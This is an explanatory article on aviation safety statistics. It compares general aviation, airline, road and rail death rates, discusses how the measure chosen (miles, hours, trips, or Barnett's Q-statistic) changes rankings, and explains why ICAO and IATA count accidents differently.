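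AOPA's *Overall Accident Data* combines crop spraying with small charter aeroplanes under "commercial fixed-wing", which had a fatal accident rate of 0.42 in 2020, 0.22 in 2022 and 0.33 in 2023. Crop sprayers had two more fatal accidents than charters in 2023, but without separate flying hours we can't tell which is more dangerous. The answer hardly matters to travellers, because crop sprayers don't carry paying passengers.

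One year of helicopter data is too little to show whether commercial or noncommercial flying is safer. AOPA's 2023 fatal accident rates were 0.69 for noncommercial helicopters and 0.55 for commercial ones. In 2024 the order reversed, with Vertical Aviation International's figures at 0.34 under Part 91 and 0.46 under Part 135. The groups are not quite the same, and the accident counts are very small. *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* gives 88 accidents at a rate of 2.99 per 100,000 hours, which implies about 2.9 million hours. The two 2024 fatal rates are therefore based on a combined total of between 10 and 14 fatal accidents.

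Fatal accident rates also vary by location. The Idaho Transportation Department (2026) reports five fatal accidents in roughly 123,000 hours of flying in the state in 2024. That is 4.1 per 100,000 hours, about six times the national rate. Idaho's rate was 1.5 in 2021 and 5.3 in 2022, so the exact figure for one year means little, but it was at least twice the national rate in almost every year from 2018 to 2025. The national average is therefore a poor guide for a visitor planning a flight in Idaho.

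### Where the gap with the airlines comes from

Corporate flights operate under general aviation rules and still come close to airline safety, so the legal category can't be the main cause of the safety gap. Recreational and business pilots fly the same aircraft with very different safety records, so the aircraft can't be the whole cause either. The remaining causes are hard to separate because an airline passenger gets a second pilot, a jet, a dispatcher and a long runway all at once.

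**Crew and training.** An airliner has at least two pilots, who can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. In most light aircraft one person flies, navigates, talks to controllers and handles any emergency. Crews vary under Part 135, where the NTSB found that about 550 of 1,850 certificate holders were limited to a single pilot or a single captain. The corporate rate in NBAA's table was about a twelfth of the rate for business travellers who fly themselves. This fits the idea that professional crews matter a great deal, but those crews also fly better aircraft, so they can't account for the whole difference. According to an AOPA article, insurers began to offer lower premiums to companies whose pilots trained in advanced simulators, after accident rates fell. This is decent evidence because insurers have money at stake, although companies that pay for simulators are probably careful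 in other ways.

Burgess and colleagues found that among pilots in fatal accidents, business pilots had a median of 1,008 hours of flying and recreational pilots 511. About 73% of the business pilots and 51% of the recreational pilots held an instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud without seeing the ground. Only 7% of the business pilots and 4% of the recreational pilots had the airline transport certificate that every US airline pilot needs. Because these figures cover only pilots who crashed, they can't show how much safer an experienced pilot is without the hours that each group flew, but they do suggest why business flights had the lower rate.

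**Aircraft and engines.** Manufacturers must build airliners to stricter standards than light aircraft, with backups for important systems. Airliners also have at least two engines, while a typical private aeroplane has one piston engine. Technology makes a difference even among airliners. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025 for the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits of speed and angle, and about three times that rate for the generation before. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it sells these jets, but the difference is large.

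A second engine is less of a guarantee of safety in a small aircraft than in an airliner. In the Australian training data, accidents in multi-engine aircraft were five times as likely to be fatal as those in single-engine aeroplanes. This figure shows that having two engines doesn't make a crash less severe, but it doesn't measure how often each type has an accident.

**Weather and fatigue.** Airlines cancel or divert flights under fixed rules, and they limit how long a pilot may work. General aviation pilots have no such limit, and they usually decide alone whether to set off. Among the business-flight accidents that Burgess and colleagues studied, 73% of those in poor visibility were fatal (29 of 40), compared with 25% of those in good visibility (53 of 210). The share was 27% in daylight and 52% at other times.

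**Airports.** Airliners use long runways with weather reports and instrument approaches. Many Part 135 flights in Alaska serve places that have none of these, and air ambulance helicopters may land on unprepared ground. The FAA credits its weather cameras in Alaska with an 85% drop in weather-related accidents from 2007 to 2014. Some of that drop may have had other causes, but it suggests that better weather information can prevent crashes. The effect of runway length is harder to assess. According to AOPA's article on business aircraft, 76% of jet accidents happened on runways of 5,000 feet or more and 8% on runways under 4,000 feet. But jets mostly use long runways, and without the number of landings on each kind, these percentages can't show which is safer.

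**Dispatch and maintenance.** An airline dispatcher plans the flight, shares legal responsibility for it with the captain, and can cancel it. Part 135 does not require a dispatcher. The NTSB identified 12 accidents, which killed 45 people, involving problems a certified dispatcher could address. Another 11 people died in accidents where single-engine aircraft had questionable loading. Since 2018, airlines have also had to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and reducing risks. The FAA extended the requirement to Part 135 in April 2024, with exceptions for the smallest operators. Such programmes are rare in general aviation.

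Evidence on maintenance is thinner, and the best of it comes from the causes of accidents.

### What the causes of accidents add

Noncommercial aeroplanes had 139 fatal accidents in 2024, a rate of 0.64 per 100,000 hours. AOPA attributed 98 of them to pilots and 21 to mechanical trouble. Preventing all 21 mechanical accidents would have cut the rate to about 0.54. Preventing the 98 attributed to pilots would have cut it to about 0.19, still some 30 times the airline rate. The pilot is the largest single factor, but pilot error alone doesn't account for a gap of 100 to 1.

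"Pilot-related" is also an imprecise label, because an accident may begin with an engine problem and end with a pilot's mistake. In 2023 more people crashed fatally after a partial loss of engine power than after a total one, and AOPA suggests that pilots struggle to respond when an engine only partly fails. A second pilot, a second engine or better training could have prevented an accident like that.

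The most frequent accidents are seldom the deadliest:

| Noncommercial aeroplanes, 2024 | Accidents | Fatal | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 332 | 5 | 2% |
| Fuel management | 106 | 10 | 9% |
| Mechanical | 185 | 21 | 11% |
| Takeoff and climb | 202 | 36 | 18% |
| Weather | 23 | 14 | 61% |

Loss of control in flight causes more deaths in general aviation than any other type of accident. The aircraft stops doing what the pilot intends, often because it is flying too slowly for the wings to hold it up. This accounted for 15% of fixed-wing general aviation accidents in 2016–2025 but 44% of the deaths (Walsh, 2026, *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows*). Loss of control on the ground, such as swerving off a runway, accounted for 19% of accidents but only 1% of deaths. The analysis used NTSB records and comes from Aviation Performance Solutions, a company that sells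 training in recovering from loss of control. The FAA also ranks loss of control in flight first among causes of fatal accidents. These are shares of accidents, so they can't show that general aviation loses control more often per hour than the airlines do. But general aviation's death rate per hour from loss of control in flight alone is far above the airlines' rate from all causes.

Fuel accidents are the clearest example of what an airline's procedures prevent. In 2023, noncommercial aeroplanes had 41 accidents in which the fuel ran out and 43 in which fuel aboard didn't reach the engine, for instance because the pilot had selected an empty tank. Airline flights almost never run out of fuel, because a dispatcher and two pilots check it.

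Accidents caused by flying into cloud are relatively rare but usually fatal. A pilot who relies on seeing the ground can soon lose all sense of which way is up after entering cloud. AOPA's yearly summaries for 2017–2023 include 104 such accidents in noncommercial aeroplanes, 93 of them fatal. An instrument rating helps only if the pilot uses it. Of the 40 business flights that had accidents in poor visibility, 34 had instrument-rated pilots, but only 25 were on an instrument flight plan. Professional pilots have these accidents too. According to Vertical Aviation International, flight into cloud or poor visibility caused 30% of fatal Part 135 helicopter accidents in 2019–2024.

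### From flight hours to passenger miles

To set general aviation beside road travel, one needs deaths per passenger mile. The FAA's figures for fiscal 2024 are 337 deaths and 195 fatal accidents, at 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. They don't include distances or the number of people aboard, so the conversion has to assume both. With an average speed of 150 mph and two people aboard, counting the pilot, it goes as follows:

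1. Hours flown: 195 ÷ 0.68 × 100,000 ≈ 28.7 million.
2. Aircraft miles: 28.7 million × 150 ≈ 4.3 billion.
3. Passenger miles: 4.3 billion × 2 ≈ 8.6 billion.
4. Death rate: 337 ÷ 8.6 billion ≈ 3.9 per 100 million passenger miles.

For other assumptions, the rate is 1,175 ÷ (speed in mph × people aboard). In deaths per 100 million passenger miles, that gives:

| Average speed | 1.5 people | 2 people | 2.5 people |
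|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mph | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 150 mph | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 180 mph | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

US car occupants die at a rate of very roughly 0.5 per 100 million passenger miles, and motorcyclists at roughly 25. The central estimate for general aviation is therefore about eight times the car rate and a sixth of the motorcycle rate. Under every set of assumptions in the table, general aviation falls between the two, at 5 to 13 times as deadly per mile as a car and at most about a quarter as deadly as a motorcycle.

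The result can be checked without guessing how many people were aboard. If everyone aboard died in every fatal accident, each person's risk per hour would equal the fatal accident rate. At 150 mph, a rate of 0.68 per 100,000 hours comes to 4.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Some people survive, so the true figure should be lower, unless the aircraft that crash are fuller than average. That makes 3.9 look reasonable and 5.2 a little high.

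A larger problem is that the 28.7 million hours combine flights by fast corporate jets and crop sprayers with lessons in which students practise landings, covering many miles but finishing where they started. For a weekend trip in a private aeroplane, the noncommercial aeroplane rate is a better starting point. At 0.64 per 100,000 hours and 150 mph, the same check gives at most about 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

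### When general aviation is the right group

A two-hour ride in a friend's four-seat Cessna has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of a fatal accident, based on the rate for noncommercial aeroplanes. Two hours on an airliner has about a 1 in 8 million chance, based on the long-run rate. To judge whether the Cessna flight is safer or riskier than average, the passenger can ask whether the pilot has an instrument rating and flies often, whether the trip will end after dark, and whether the pilot has to be back for work on Monday. No published table converts the answers into a probability, but flying with an honest pilot who is willing to cancel removes some of the worst risks.

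The comparison group for a student pilot is also general aviation, preferably just instructional flying. Loss of control in flight accounted for 47% of deaths in fixed-wing instruction in 2016–2025, almost the same share as in personal flying. A student choosing a school therefore has good reason to ask how it teaches stalls and recoveries. The student may go on to fly privately for decades, and the rate for personal flying applies to those years.

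People who live near a small airport are also concerned about the risk to people on the ground. AOPA's *GA safer than ever despite recent accidents* counts 25 general aviation accidents and incidents that killed someone on the ground in 2013–2022, and compares them with the 216 people killed by lightning in the same period. Because the first figure counts events and the second counts people, the comparison slightly understates the risk from aircraft relative to lightning. The figures are also national, so they don't represent the risk to someone living at the end of a runway.

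Regulators who decide how aircraft share the sky have to count everything that flies there. They can be right to pool airliners with private aircraft, because one of each is enough for a collision. Even all of civil aviation may be too narrow a group, since the January 2025 collision involved a military aircraft, which falls outside all three civil categories. *Army Report Highlights Failures Leading Up to Fatal D.C. Collision* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the Army's own investigation cited wrong altitude readings and inadequate training and monitoring. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) describes a November 2026 National Academies study, which found that hazardous gaps that had contributed to the crash remained around the airport. Airline passengers landing there share the risk from those gaps, however good the airline's own record is.

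## Miles, hours, trips and flights as measures of exposure

US authorities usually publish aviation accident rates per flight hour. An hourly rate describes a single journey well only if each hour of the journey is about equally dangerous, and a rate per mile does so only if each mile is. Rates per flight or per trip ignore length, so they suit journeys on which most of the danger comes at the start and the end.

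### Where the danger lies

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) sorts the fatal accidents of large commercial jets by phase of flight. There were 31 worldwide from 2016 to 2025.

| Phase | Share of time on a 1.5-hour flight | Fatal accidents | Deaths aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked or taxiing | not counted | 2 | 0 |
| Takeoff and initial climb | 2% | 7 | 194 |
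| Climb | 14% | 3 | 347 |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | 68 |
| Descent and initial approach | 23% | 1 | 71 |
| Final approach and landing | 4% | 15 | 435 |

Of the 31 fatal accidents, 22 happened in the first and last few minutes, which make up about 6% of the flight. Deaths follow this pattern less closely because a few crashes account for a large share of them. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, account for nearly all the deaths in the climb row. Boeing leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed just after takeoff in June 2025 and killed 241 people aboard, because its cause was still officially undetermined. Including it would raise the deaths at takeoff and initial climb from 194 to 435.

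A rough calculation shows that the length of a flight has little effect on its risk. The world's large jets averaged about 2.4 hours per flight in 2025, of which about 100 minutes would have been cruise. Suppose that cruise carries 10% of the risk of an average flight, in line with the three fatal accidents during cruise, and that only this part of the risk grows with time. A flight with eight hours of cruise then has 0.9 + 0.1 × (480 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.4 times the average risk, whereas a rate per hour would give about 3.7 times. Three accidents are weak evidence for the 10% share, but doubling it would raise the result only to about 1.8.

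Barnett (2007), in *Measure for measure*, drew a similar conclusion from the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006. Only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. The 15 flights averaged 626 miles, against about 750 for all such flights. If danger grew with distance, long flights would be over-represented among the accidents. Barnett estimates that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is roughly three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the miles and the hours in the air are almost the same.

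On a highway, risk builds up almost evenly along the route, as Perkins noted in *Science News*. A rate per mile is therefore a sensible measure for driving. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* gives 4.4 driver deaths per billion kilometres on American rural interstates in 2000 and uses this figure to find the trip length at which driving and flying are equally risky.

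For private flying, hours are a reasonable compromise, because many flights end where they began and few landing accidents are fatal.

### Rankings that changed with the measure

In *Crash Risks in EU Transport* (1999), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, published death rates for the European Union by both distance and time. The first two columns show these rates, and dividing the second by the first gives the average speed in the third.

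| | Deaths per 100 million km | Deaths per 100 million hours | Implied speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 7.5 | 30 | 4 |
| Car | 0.8 | 30 | 38 |
| Air | 0.08 | 36.5 | 456 |
| Bus and coach | 0.08 | 2 | 25 |
| Rail | 0.04 | 2 | 50 |

Air travel had a tenth of the car's death rate per kilometre but a slightly higher rate per hour. Both columns describe the same deaths, and the link between them is simple:

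deaths per hour = deaths per kilometre × speed in kilometres per hour

The death rate for air travel was a tenth of the rate for cars per kilometre, but 1.2 times the rate for cars per hour, because aircraft covered about 12 times as much ground in an hour. Walking is slower than driving, so although it was nine times as deadly per kilometre, it was equally deadly per hour.

Within a few years, air travel probably no longer had a higher death rate per hour than car travel. ETSC's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) put air travel at 0.035 deaths per 100 million kilometres and 16 per 100 million hours, less than half the earlier figures. The car's hourly rate would have had to fall by almost half to stay below that. But deaths on flights within the EU varied so much from year to year that ETSC averaged them with an estimate from worldwide records, so some of the drop may come from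 the method. ETSC also warned that the average rate per kilometre understates the risk of short flights, and judged the train safer for trips under 600 kilometres.

British figures changed the ranking in another way, by counting journeys. Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, gives the number of passengers killed per 100 million journeys:

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0 | 6 | 4 |
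| Car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rail | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Flying was therefore as dangerous as driving in 2000 and 1.5 times as dangerous in 1999. But *Safe as houses*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives 1999 death rates of 0.02 per billion passenger kilometres by air and 2.8 by car, which makes driving 140 times as dangerous as flying that year.

The two sets of figures conflict because air journeys are much longer than car journeys. Dividing the figures per journey by the figures per kilometre gives an average journey of roughly 3,000 kilometres by air and about 14 by car. The figures per journey therefore compare something like a flight from London to Cyprus with a drive across town. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is of little use to a traveller because nobody chooses between those two journeys.

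### Whether the reversal survives

The current British table gives rates only per kilometre. An answer to Parliament from the Department for Transport lists air travel at 0.0 deaths per billion passenger kilometres in every year from 2011 to 2021, cars at 1.1 to 1.4 and rail at 0.1 to 0.2. In figures that run to 2025, the road safety charity Brake reports 2 car occupant deaths per billion miles, or about 1.2 per billion kilometres.

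Those figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether flying would still look as dangerous as driving per journey. A printed 0.0 can be anything below 0.05, so even the 0.02 of 1999 would appear as 0.0 today. A rate of 0.05 would mean 15 deaths per 100 million journeys for a 3,000-kilometre flight, compared with about 1.7 for a 14-kilometre drive at the current car rate. The air figure also isn't limited to airlines. The Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* (2024) defines it as covering UK-registered aircraft, including helicopters, in British and foreign airspace, and advises care in comparing different kinds of transport.

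Data from elsewhere suggest that whether a flight is riskier than the 14-kilometre British drive depends on the airline. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, according to an MIT study cited by the trade site AviationPros. That is about 7 deaths per 100 million boardings, four times the risk of the drive. For US airlines, AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* reports one death per 97 million boardings, which is a lower risk than that of the drive.

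The American figure comes from a 2026 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which found airlines safer than other transport by distance, time and trip. The size of the advantage depends on the measure. AviationPros gives 0.011 deaths per billion miles for airlines and 6.9 for cars and light trucks, a ratio of about 600. Per hour, the ratio is about 50, if the average speeds implied by the old ETSC figures still roughly hold. Per trip, it is about 6, comparing one boarding, which averages some 940 miles, with a nine-mile drive. The research centre behind the study receives money from Boeing, though the university says the company took no part in this work.

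### Miles or hours

In *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed* (US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 2015), Morris argues that hours are the right measure for every kind of transport. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so dividing deaths by distance makes fast travel look safer just because it is fast. If an hour in a car at 100 mph is twice as dangerous as an hour at 50 mph, the two cars have the same death rate per mile, which Morris calls an absurdity.

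If someone has to drive 100 miles, doubling both the speed and the danger per hour leaves the risk for the trip unchanged, because the drive takes half as long. Discover's *Planes vs. Cars* points out that people choose a destination, not a number of hours to spend travelling. Risk per hour does suit someone who wants to fill a free afternoon, and it allows comparisons with activities that cover no distance. ETSC used this measure in 1999 to estimate that the death rate in road transport was 40 times the rate at work.

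Morris makes a stronger case against measuring risk per head of population. A US government comparison on that basis made motor vehicles look 13 times as dangerous as motorcycles because Americans spend far more time in cars. Morris also shows that an average rate per hour can hide large differences in risk. The risk to car occupants peaks late on Friday and Saturday nights, especially for young men.

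The choice of measure can affect trends as well as rankings. Cook's *NTSB: Part 121 Fatality Rates Down* reports that the average US airline trip grew by about 214 miles between 2001 and 2017, while total miles rose by 12% and total hours by 4%. With the same number of accidents in both years, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 11% and the rate per hour by 4%, but the rate per flight would have risen because airlines flew fewer, longer trips.

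### Barnett's nine measures

Barnett collected nine safety measures in recent use and favoured the death risk per flight, or Q-statistic, which is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight and a seat at random will be killed. To see whether the choice of measure mattered, Barnett calculated how closely each of the other eight correlated with Q from year to year on US domestic airline flights in 1987–2006. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions.

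| Measure | Correlation with death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million passenger miles | 0.57 |
| Deaths per million passengers carried | 0.56 |
| Hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) per million departures | 0.56 |
| Deaths per million citizens | 0.53 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.41 |
| Fatal accidents per flight hour | 0.35 |
| All accidents per flight hour | −0.13 |
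| All accidents per million departures | −0.18 |

Barnett's case for Q rests on four general points:

1. The length of a flight has almost no effect on a passenger's risk of death. This counts against miles and hours.
2. "Fatal accident" is too broad a category. It covers a crash that kills all 300 passengers and one that kills a single passenger out of 300. Pilots' skill and fire-resistant cabins save lives in accidents that still count as fatal, so a fatal accident rate misses the improvement.
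3. The number of deaths depends on how many people happened to be aboard. An airliner that hits a mountain with 120 passengers doesn't reveal a safety problem three times as bad as one that does so with 40. And 15 deaths among 15 passengers mean something very different from 15 among 250.
4. The total number of accidents is a poor guide to the risk of death. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on a disused airstrip without a single death. It counts as one accident, like a crash that kills everyone.

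Two other comparisons support the last point. Accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Among major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996, those with more accidents tended to have lower death rates. An older presentation by Barnett gives correlations with death rates of −0.10 for minor incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so leaving out the trivial events made the indicator worse.

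Something similar happened worldwide in 2025. Accidents fell from 54 to 51 despite more flights, but IATA reports that fatality risk, its version of Q, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

The negative correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. With only 20 yearly values, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the two negative figures are well inside that range. Fatal accidents were also so rare that the death risk in any one year was largely a matter of luck, so even a perfect measure of the underlying danger would have correlated only weakly with it. The table also can't show that Q is the right measure, because Q is the standard for comparing the others. The argument for Q therefore depends on the four points, and the first three seem sound for airlines.

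### Calculating the Q-statistic

The formula is:

Q = (sum of the fractions of passengers killed on each flight) ÷ (number of flights)

A flight with no deaths adds zero to the sum. Pelican Air, an invented airline, carries 40 million passengers on 500,000 flights and has three fatal accidents.

| Accident | Passengers aboard | Killed | Fraction killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small turboprop hits a hillside | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
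| Jet runs off the runway and burns | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Jet lands short of the runway | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 55 | 1.25 |

Q is 1.25 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 400,000. The fatal accident rate is 3 in 500,000, or 1 in 167,000, which overstates a passenger's risk because most people on board survived two of the three accidents. Deaths per passenger carried are 55 in 40 million, or 1 in 727,000. If the aircraft that hit the hillside had been a jet with 140 passengers, deaths per passenger carried would have risen to about 1 in 229,000, while Q would have stayed the same.

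US safety officials use the same sum, but they include crew and express the result as the equivalent number of aircraft lost with everyone aboard ("full losses"). According to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft in 1987–2000, equivalent to 43.9 full losses. The *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, lists 65 such accidents, equivalent to 13.9 full losses. Accidents per year therefore fell by about half, while full losses per year fell by about four fifths, so a count of accidents would have missed much of the improvement.

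Barnett found that Q for domestic jet flights in developed countries fell from 1 in 1 million in the 1960s to 1 in 13 million in the 1990s and 1 in 70 million in 2000–2006. These figures leave out terrorist and criminal acts, such as the hijackings of September 2001.

### Questions that Q answers badly

Barnett now prefers deaths per boarding, the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried, to Q as a measure of passengers' risk. Passengers aren't spread evenly across flights, because a large aircraft carries more of them than a small one. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) reports that aircraft in fatal accidents in 2008–2017 had an average of 62 passengers aboard, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights. Q therefore made flying look more dangerous than it was for the average passenger. *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents* (Barnett and Curtis, 1991)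 had already noted that passengers don't choose flights at random.

Both measures average the same fractions. Q gives every flight equal weight, while deaths per boarding weights each flight by the number of passengers aboard. The difference is noticeable, but much smaller than the differences between countries:

| Countries, 2008–2017 | Death risk per flight | Death risk per boarding |
|---|---|---|
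| Lowest risk | 1 in 24.3 million | 1 in 33.2 million |
| Intermediate | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Higher risk | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The highest-risk group is about 30 times as dangerous as the lowest by one measure and 28 times by the other. Barnett still considers raw death counts almost useless for judging whether such a difference could be due to chance, because a few crashes of large aircraft dominate them. An analyst comparing two airlines may therefore want the fractions that go into Q, but deaths per boarding are more useful to a nervous passenger.

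Comparing a flight with a car trip is harder because the equivalent of Q for cars, the death risk per trip, averages school runs with drives across Texas. Someone choosing between a nonstop flight and a 400-mile drive needs the death risk per boarding for the flight and the death risk per mile, multiplied by 400, for the drive. A trip with one connection counts as two boardings.

The rest of a trip can add more risk than the main part. In one of ETSC's examples from 1999, a commuter walks two kilometres in total and takes a bus for eight. The bus had a tenth of the car's death rate, but the whole trip had nearly twice the car's rate per kilometre because walking was so dangerous. Comparing only the bus and the car would have led the commuter to choose the trip that was more dangerous for them.

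Q is also a bad measure of the harm accidents do to society. A crash that kills all 20 passengers on a turboprop adds as much to Q as one that kills all 400 on a large jet. Deaths outside the aircraft add nothing. When a UPS cargo jet crashed on takeoff in Louisville in November 2025, it killed three people aboard and 11 on the ground, according to Boeing. The jet carried no passengers, so the crash doesn't affect a passenger Q. Two weeks earlier, another cargo jet veered off a runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, killing two people outside the aircraft and nobody aboard. That accident would still add nothing to a version of Q that includes crew. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing such accidents needs the total number of deaths.

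## Which deaths and accidents are counted in air, road and rail figures

Most comparisons of cars, trains and airliners count only deaths among people travelling in the vehicle. Savage (2013), in *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes*, calculated these death rates for 2000–2009, and USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives newer ones. The table shows both sets of rates as deaths per billion passenger miles.

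| | 2000–2009 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 213 | 306 (2023) |
| Car or light truck | 7.3 | 5.3 (2023) |
| Intercity and commuter rail | 0.43 | 0.1 (2023) |
| Metro and other urban rail | 0.24 (from 2002) | 1.9 (2024) |
| Bus | 0.11 | 0.9 (2024, public transit only) |
| Commercial aviation | 0.07 | 0.03 (2023) |

The 2023 rate for intercity and commuter trains is based on a single death, so the newer column doesn't show that these trains have become four times as safe. In Savage's yearly figures, passenger deaths on these trains ranged from none in 1995 to 58 in 1993, or from 0 to 4.2 per billion passenger miles. Even the ten-year average depends heavily on one year, since 24 of its 70 deaths happened in 2008.

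Buses haven't become eight times as dangerous either. Savage counted every bus with room for more than ten passengers, including school, charter and intercity buses. All American buses had 32 occupant deaths in 2023, or less than 0.1 per billion. The two urban rail figures may not cover the same events, because the older one counts only deaths aboard trains.

The air figures also differ in scope. The older one covers scheduled airlines, while the newer one includes on-demand air taxis. USAFacts lists 787 deaths in US air travel for 2003–2023, of which air taxis accounted for 72% and scheduled flights for 23%, so the newest rate for airlines alone is probably well below 0.03.

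The car row includes drivers, but the bus, rail and air rows leave out crews. According to *Transportation safety over time*, The Journalist's Resource's summary of Savage's paper, a quarter of the roughly 40 people who died on buses each year were drivers or other employees. Including them would raise the bus rate from 0.11 to about 0.14.

Counting injuries instead of deaths can reverse a ranking. USAFacts gives 54 injuries per 100 million passenger miles on transit buses and 42 in cars and light trucks, although the death rate in cars is about six times the rate on buses. The aviation figure is 0.004, but it covers only serious injuries. Savage compared deaths partly because authorities report them more consistently than injuries.

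### Trespassers and level crossings

American railways recorded 3 passenger deaths in 2009. In the same year, 417 trespassers died on railway property and 245 people died while using level crossings, where a road crosses the track. The total, including employees and others, was 695.

Dividing the 3 passenger deaths by the year's 17.5 billion passenger miles gives 0.17 per billion. Dividing all 695 deaths by the same mileage gives about 40 per billion, more than five times the rate for cars, but this comparison is misleading because freight trains caused many of the deaths and add nothing to passenger miles. Savage therefore also compares deaths outside trains with the miles travelled by all trains. Together, about one trespasser or crossing user died per million train miles.

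Passenger trains still kill some of these trespassers and crossing users. If they killed only a tenth of the 662, that would be 3.8 deaths per billion passenger miles, more than 20 times the passengers' own death rate that year. Someone comparing the total harm from trains and cars would need to know the actual share killed by passenger trains.

Passenger deaths are easy to confuse with total deaths, which include people outside the train. Savage's rate for long-haul trains, 0.43 per billion passenger miles, is 70 passenger deaths divided by 163 billion passenger miles, so it already excludes people outside the trains. The Journalist's Resource mistakenly gives 0.43 as the overall death rate, and about 0.15 as the rate after excluding those people.

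Trespasser deaths also include some suicides. An average of 876 people a year died on mainline railways in 2000–2009. Of these, 85 to 110 were possibly suicides, and only about seven were passengers.

A driver's death at a public level crossing can appear in both the rail and the road totals, so adding the published rows together counts some people twice. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics subtracts such deaths from rail when it calculates a total for all transport.

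### Pedestrians and cyclists

Adding pedestrians and cyclists changes the car's death rate much less. According to The Journalist's Resource, an average of 6,067 pedestrians and cyclists died each year in collisions with vehicles in 2000–2009, 4,930 of them hit by privately driven cars and trucks. Cars and light trucks covered about 4.1 trillion passenger miles a year, so these deaths add 1.2 per billion passenger miles to the 7.3 for occupants, raising the rate by 16% to 8.5. The added 1.2 is still about 18 times the death rate for airline passengers.

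Car occupants have become safer since then, but pedestrians and cyclists probably haven't. If private cars and trucks still hit about four fifths of the 8,480 pedestrians and cyclists killed in 2023, the rate of these deaths has risen from 1.2 to about 1.5 per billion passenger miles. The occupants' death rate fell from 7.3 to 5.3 over the same period, so counting only occupant deaths overstates how much safer driving has become.

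Even the combined rate leaves out people in other vehicles. When a motorcycle collides with another vehicle, about 70 motorcyclists die for every person in the other vehicle. The motorcyclists' deaths go into the motorcycle row even if a car driver caused the crash. The row therefore gives a fair idea of the risk of riding a motorcycle, but it doesn't show how much of that risk comes from other people's driving.

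### Falls in stations

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns against comparing its death totals for different kinds of transport because the definitions differ. Its rail and transit totals include some deaths not caused by a moving train or bus, such as those from falls in transit stations or a railway employee's death in a workshed fire. The air total excludes airport deaths not caused by moving aircraft, and the road total excludes deaths in car repair shops.

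A passenger's fatal fall on the stairs counts toward the transit total if it happens in a subway station, but not toward the air total if it happens in an airport terminal. The Bureau says this difference in counting may overstate the risk of rail and transit.

The warning matters less for Savage's urban rail rate, which covers only people aboard trains. But that rate includes deaths from assaults and other violence, while the bus rate excludes victims of crime. The two rates, 0.24 for urban rail and 0.11 for buses, therefore don't show which is more likely to have a fatal crash.

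### Why ICAO's accident rate is higher than IATA's

ICAO reported 85 airline accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. The flight totals are almost the same, so the rates differ because of what each organisation counts as an accident.

| | Flights and aircraft | What counts as an accident | Accidents in 2025 | Fatal accidents |
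|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | A death, a serious injury, or damage that would normally need major repair | 85 | 4 |
| IATA | Scheduled and charter flights, including cargo, by jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | A death, or major damage above a cost threshold | 51 | 8 |
| Boeing | Commercial jets over 27,216 kg, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | Much like ICAO, but without nonfatal turbulence injuries | 36 | 3 |
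| Airbus | Revenue flights by mostly Western-built jets carrying more than 40 passengers | A death, or the loss of the aircraft | 6 | 3 |

The wider scope of IATA's count should give it more accidents than ICAO. It has fewer mainly because of two differences.

The first difference is injuries. If a passenger breaks an ankle in turbulence, ICAO counts the flight as an accident because the injury is serious, even if the aircraft is undamaged. IATA does not count it. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists turbulence as the most common type of airliner accident, with an average of 22.6 a year in 2020–2024. That average comes from a different database, but it suggests that turbulence could explain a large part of the 34-accident gap.

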